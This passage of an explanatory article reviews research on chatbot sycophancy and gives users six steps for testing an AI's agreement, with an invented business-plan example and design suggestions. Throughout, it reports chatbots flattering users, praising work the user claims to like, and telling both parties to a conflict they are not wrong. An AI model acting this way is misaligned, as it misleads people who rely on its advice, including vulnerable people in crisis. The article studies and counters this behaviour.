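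The evidence about people in crisis differs from the rest because it comes from individual cases. Cheng and colleagues cite cases in which people who harmed or killed themselves had been using sycophantic chatbots, but these can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Their own experiments used low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. An average effect among people recalling a row over a party invitation doesn't show how dangerous sycophancy is for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality.

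Self-rated judgement may be an especially misleading guide to risk when a user is severely depressed. A person with severe depression can have a very low opinion of their own judgement and still be certain that their family would be better off without them. They would score as unsure on a questionnaire, but a chatbot that agreed with this belief could do more harm than one that overpraised a business plan.

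## How to test an AI's agreement before relying on it

When a chatbot agrees with users, they can't tell from its answer whether it would also have agreed with the opposite view. They can learn more by asking differently and looking for evidence elsewhere. The six steps below take some effort, so they suit decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

| Step | How far researchers have tested it |
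|---|---|
| 1. Write down an answer and a confidence level before asking | Partly. AI advice has more influence when it comes first, but a written answer may not protect against agreement |
| 2. Ask a neutral question in a new chat | Well tested on chatbots, but not on users' decisions |
| 3. Ask again with the opposite view stated | Only as a measure of sycophancy. Its value to users rests on reasoning |
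| 4. Name what would prove the view wrong | A similar exercise improved calibration in a task without AI |
| 5. Check one decisive fact outside the chat | Not directly. This step rests on reasoning |
| 6. Score past confidence against outcomes | Feedback improved calibration but did not clearly reduce overreliance |

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when a person and an AI already agree. Most of the evidence therefore comes from advice that contradicted people or didn't take their views into account.

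### Recording a view first

In 2024, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reported two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony. Those who answered before seeing an incorrect AI assessment made judgements closer to the testimony than those who saw the assessment first. Because the first group hadn't yet seen the AI's mistake when they answered, this comparison shows that incorrect advice makes judgements worse, but it doesn't show whether answering first protects the final decision.

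The order of information seems to matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who had read the reviews first often didn't revise their opinion at all. But those people had evidence to compare with the summary. Ines might have only her own opinion, and writing it down could make her more attached to it. The main reason to record her opinion and confidence level is that she otherwise can't see how far the chat moved her or score herself afterwards.

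### Asking without giving the answer away

Chatbots agree more with assertions than with questions, so Dubois and colleagues tested whether turning assertions into questions would reduce sycophancy. They gave the three models from their wording experiment the same kinds of claims, with four sets of instructions. Lower coefficients again mean less sycophantic replies, and the last column converts the coefficients into the odds of exceeding any given score.

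| Remedy | Coefficient | Odds compared with no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| An instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Rewriting the claim as a question in one step | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Rewriting the claim as a question in two steps | −0.55 | 0.19 |

In the one-step version, the chatbot restated the user's claim as a question and then answered it, with the original claim still in the conversation. In the two-step version, one model rewrote the claim as a question and passed only the question to a second model. This version worked best, which may be because the second model never received the user's opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only slightly, less than the plain instruction did.

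A user can imitate the two-step version by asking a neutral version of their question in a new chat. This should work for the same reason, but the researchers did not test questions that people had rewritten themselves, nor did they measure whether the answers became more accurate.

A neutral question should also leave out whose work it is and whether the user likes it. Naveed and Fain compared a chatbot's feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without such remarks. Excluding ties, the chatbot's ordinary version gave more positive feedback than it did without the remark in 95% of comparisons when the user claimed to like the work, 80% when the user claimed to have written it, and 2% when the user claimed to dislike it. Saying "I did not write" the work had little effect, at 46%, where 50% would mean no effect.

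### Asking from both sides

A neutral question may still get a slanted answer, for instance because the details a user includes reveal what they hope to hear. A more direct test is to state each view in turn and check whether the AI agrees with both. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of messages that described the same personal conflict from opposite sides. In 24.6% of the pairs, the ordinary chatbot told both people they were not in the wrong. An instruction to be objective reduced this only to 19.4%.

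Suppose Paul tries this test on the chatbot from the business quiz. It repeats his answer 70% of the time and otherwise gives its own, which is right 80% of the time. He asks the same yes/no question in two new chats, claiming that the answer is yes in one and no in the other. In 70% of cases the chatbot agrees with him both times, and he learns nothing. In the other 30% it gives the same answer in both chats, which must be its own because it contradicts what he said in one of them. If that answer matches Paul's real view, his confidence should rise from 70% to 90%, compared with 74% after a single agreeing answer.

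This calculation assumes the chatbot's own answer would be the same in both chats. Paul also needs to turn off any feature that carries information from one chat to another. The test can expose worthless agreement, but it can't prove an answer is true, since a chatbot may make the same mistake whatever the user says.

### What calibration exercises improve

The fourth and sixth steps give users a structured way to doubt themselves. Batista and Griffiths found that a sycophantic chatbot tends to leave out evidence that conflicts with a user's idea, so it helps to name in advance the evidence to look for.

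*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of improving people's confidence judgements. In an experiment that involved no AI, 241 people used facts such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Before rating their confidence, one group had to say what might favour the opposite answer and why their own might be wrong. Another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. A third first practised on 20 cases, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been too confident. A control group did none of these.

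| Method | Accuracy | Calibration | Users' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of the opposite | Better | Better | More demanding, and people tended to like it less |
| Betting | Better | No clear change | No worse |
| Feedback | Better | Better | No worse, but it took extra time |

The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the opposite-thinking and feedback groups rated theirs. People who need calibration may therefore be the least likely to look for it.

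In a further experiment with 117 people, Ma and colleagues combined the feedback method with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. People who had received feedback rejected correct advice less often and made more accurate decisions, both before and after seeing the AI's answer. Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice, since the comparison group did not get the 20 cases with answers.

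Overreliance did not fall significantly. This matters most here because the measure included false confirmations. Each person saw only five cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. People who had received feedback were also more likely to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, which led them to make more errors when the AI's confidence was misleading.

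Shaw and Nave were better able to help people reject wrong advice when they combined feedback with money. In an experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The experiment didn't test feedback and payment separately.

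### Why payment and reminders are not enough

Payment alone seems to have much less effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI almost always got wrong.

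Without payment, access to the AI's advice cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Participants without AI in that experiment were right about 28% of the time, close to their average confidence. People with AI access also admitted ignorance far less often, and in one experiment the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 44% to 3%.

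In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Payment raised accuracy with AI by about 5–7 percentage points, to 14–17%, but paid participants without AI got 27–33% right. Payment made people ask for advice a little less often but hardly changed their confidence when AI was available (73.5, compared with 75.9). In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI got about 17% right and 81% wrong, which works out to a loss of 38 cents over six questions, compared with no loss if they had declined them all.

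The experiments were designed as a worst case, so they don't show how often AI misleads people. The wrong answers didn't depend on what participants believed, so the experiments showed overreliance without sycophancy. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere.

Reminding people that AI makes mistakes has had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people judge whether images of invented tissue samples contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI consistently gave wrong advice on one type of sample. On those samples, people made errors 29% of the time if they were told nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% if they had read that it was 80% correct, and 13% if they had read that it was 20% wrong. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so it is unclear which wording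 works better. In a second experiment, a general reminder that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors from about 30% to 17%. In a third, people who received the reminder still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it did not significantly reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible, because the 95% interval for the effect on feeling in the right ran from a fall of 0.19 standard deviations to a rise of 0.03. A banner that only identified the chatbot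 as AI had no detectable effect, even on trust.

A difference between the two tasks may explain these results. Vicente and Matute's participants could see from the tissue sample that the advice was wrong, whereas people discussing a quarrel had only their own account and the chatbot's reply. A reminder may work mainly when users have something to check the answer against, which the fifth step provides.

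A fact is decisive if one possible answer would change the decision. The source used to check it should not be prone to the same mistake as the chatbot, so a second chatbot is a weak check. Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash their hardest film question, about the vehicle a character drives, and all three got it wrong.

### The six steps applied to Ines's plan

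The figures in this example are invented. Ines expects 400 people to buy the half-price first box. She will lose $20 on each customer who leaves after that box and earn $200 from each who stays a year. Her fixed costs are $50,000. If everyone stays, she will make $30,000.

1. **Record a view.** She writes, "The plan will at least break even in its first year: 80%."
2. **Ask neutrally.** In a new chat, she gives the costs and asks whether a business like this would break even. She doesn't mention that the plan is hers or that she assumes everyone will stay. The chatbot's answer is that it could, if enough customers stay.
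3. **Ask from both sides.** In one new chat, she claims that the plan will break even, and in another that it will lose money. The chatbot agrees both times, so she gives its agreement no weight and stays at 80%.
4. **Name a disproof.** She works out what share of customers, *s*, must stay for her to break even. Solving 400 × (200*s* − 20(1 − *s*)) = 50,000 gives about 66%. She then writes a second prediction: "Similar firms keep at least 66% of their first-box customers for a year: 80%."
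5. **Check one fact.** She reads a meal-kit company's published accounts and calls someone who used to run such a firm. Both sources put the figure near 20%. At that rate she would lose $40,400, slightly more than her savings.
6. **Keep score.** She marks the second prediction as wrong and adds it to her tally.

If the figure had been 75%, she could have expected a profit of $8,000, and the same check would have supported the plan.

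Her tally now covers 20 predictions:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 20 points |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |

Ma and colleagues summarise a table like this by averaging the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each row by its number of predictions. For Ines, this is (5 × 10 + 10 × 20 + 5 × 30) ÷ 20 = 20 points. She is right 60% of the time whether she says 70% or 90%, so her extra certainty doesn't predict accuracy. If she had treated her first 80% as 60% before opening the chat, she would have seen a two-in-five chance of losing money.

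Small tallies can be misleading. Someone who is right 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer out of ten, but only about a 3% chance of getting 12 or fewer out of 20. Ines can build a longer record quickly by predicting what each outside check will show, as she did in the fourth step. The business itself would give her only one result, after a year, and none if she drops the plan.

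### What designers would have to build in

No experiment has recorded which of these steps confident users skip, but we can make reasonable guesses. Ines would probably write down her answer, since she already has one. She might also ask for the opposite view, because some older studies found that confident people were more willing to read opposing material. She has less reason to ask a neutral question about something she thinks she knows. She seems most likely to skip the outside check and the tally, because they take time and feel unnecessary to someone who expects to be right.

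*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cautions that people's behaviour may differ from their own account of it, so asking users whether they check an AI's agreement would not establish whether they do. Protections for confident users should therefore not depend on those users feeling doubt.

Rewriting claims as questions is the easiest of these to automate and has the best evidence. A chatbot could do it for every request for advice, without any effort from the user. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user meant, especially in medical or mental health conversations, and that it could make answers evasive or remove comfort when someone needs it. They recommend exceptions for conversations in which people want reassurance. Showing users the rewritten question would let them correct it. A chatbot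 could also run the opposite-view test in the background and tell users when its two answers conflict, though this is untested.

Other steps need the user to take part, so the design has to make them hard to skip. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such a design with 214 people online. After reading an AI's plan and draft, some participants had to respond to a prompt before they could continue. One set of prompts was about the plan's assumptions. Another had participants name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A prompt like these could help Ines notice her assumption about customers staying, but she would still need the real figure. For a large financial decision, the chatbot could name the fact that matters most and link to an original source instead of summarising it.

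Products for tasks where the right answer later becomes known, such as sales forecasting, could keep a tally of users' accuracy. Users could enter their prediction and how confident they are in it before seeing the AI's, and later see how often the predictions they made with 80% confidence came true. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this would improve users' calibration without making the product less pleasant, although it might not stop them from accepting a mistake they share with the AI.

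The main obstacle is that people tend to prefer a more agreeable assistant, as Naveed and Fain's ratings showed. The benefit of a less agreeable one may also not show up on easy tasks. In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails with feedback from one of the four versions of their chatbot. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the ordinary version, but their final emails were no better. Designers could keep the more demanding steps for decisions about money, health or law, where a missed mistake does more harm than some irritation. Developers who choose features by satisfaction ratings alone would probably remove those steps, so they would also need to measure how often users' final decisions are right.
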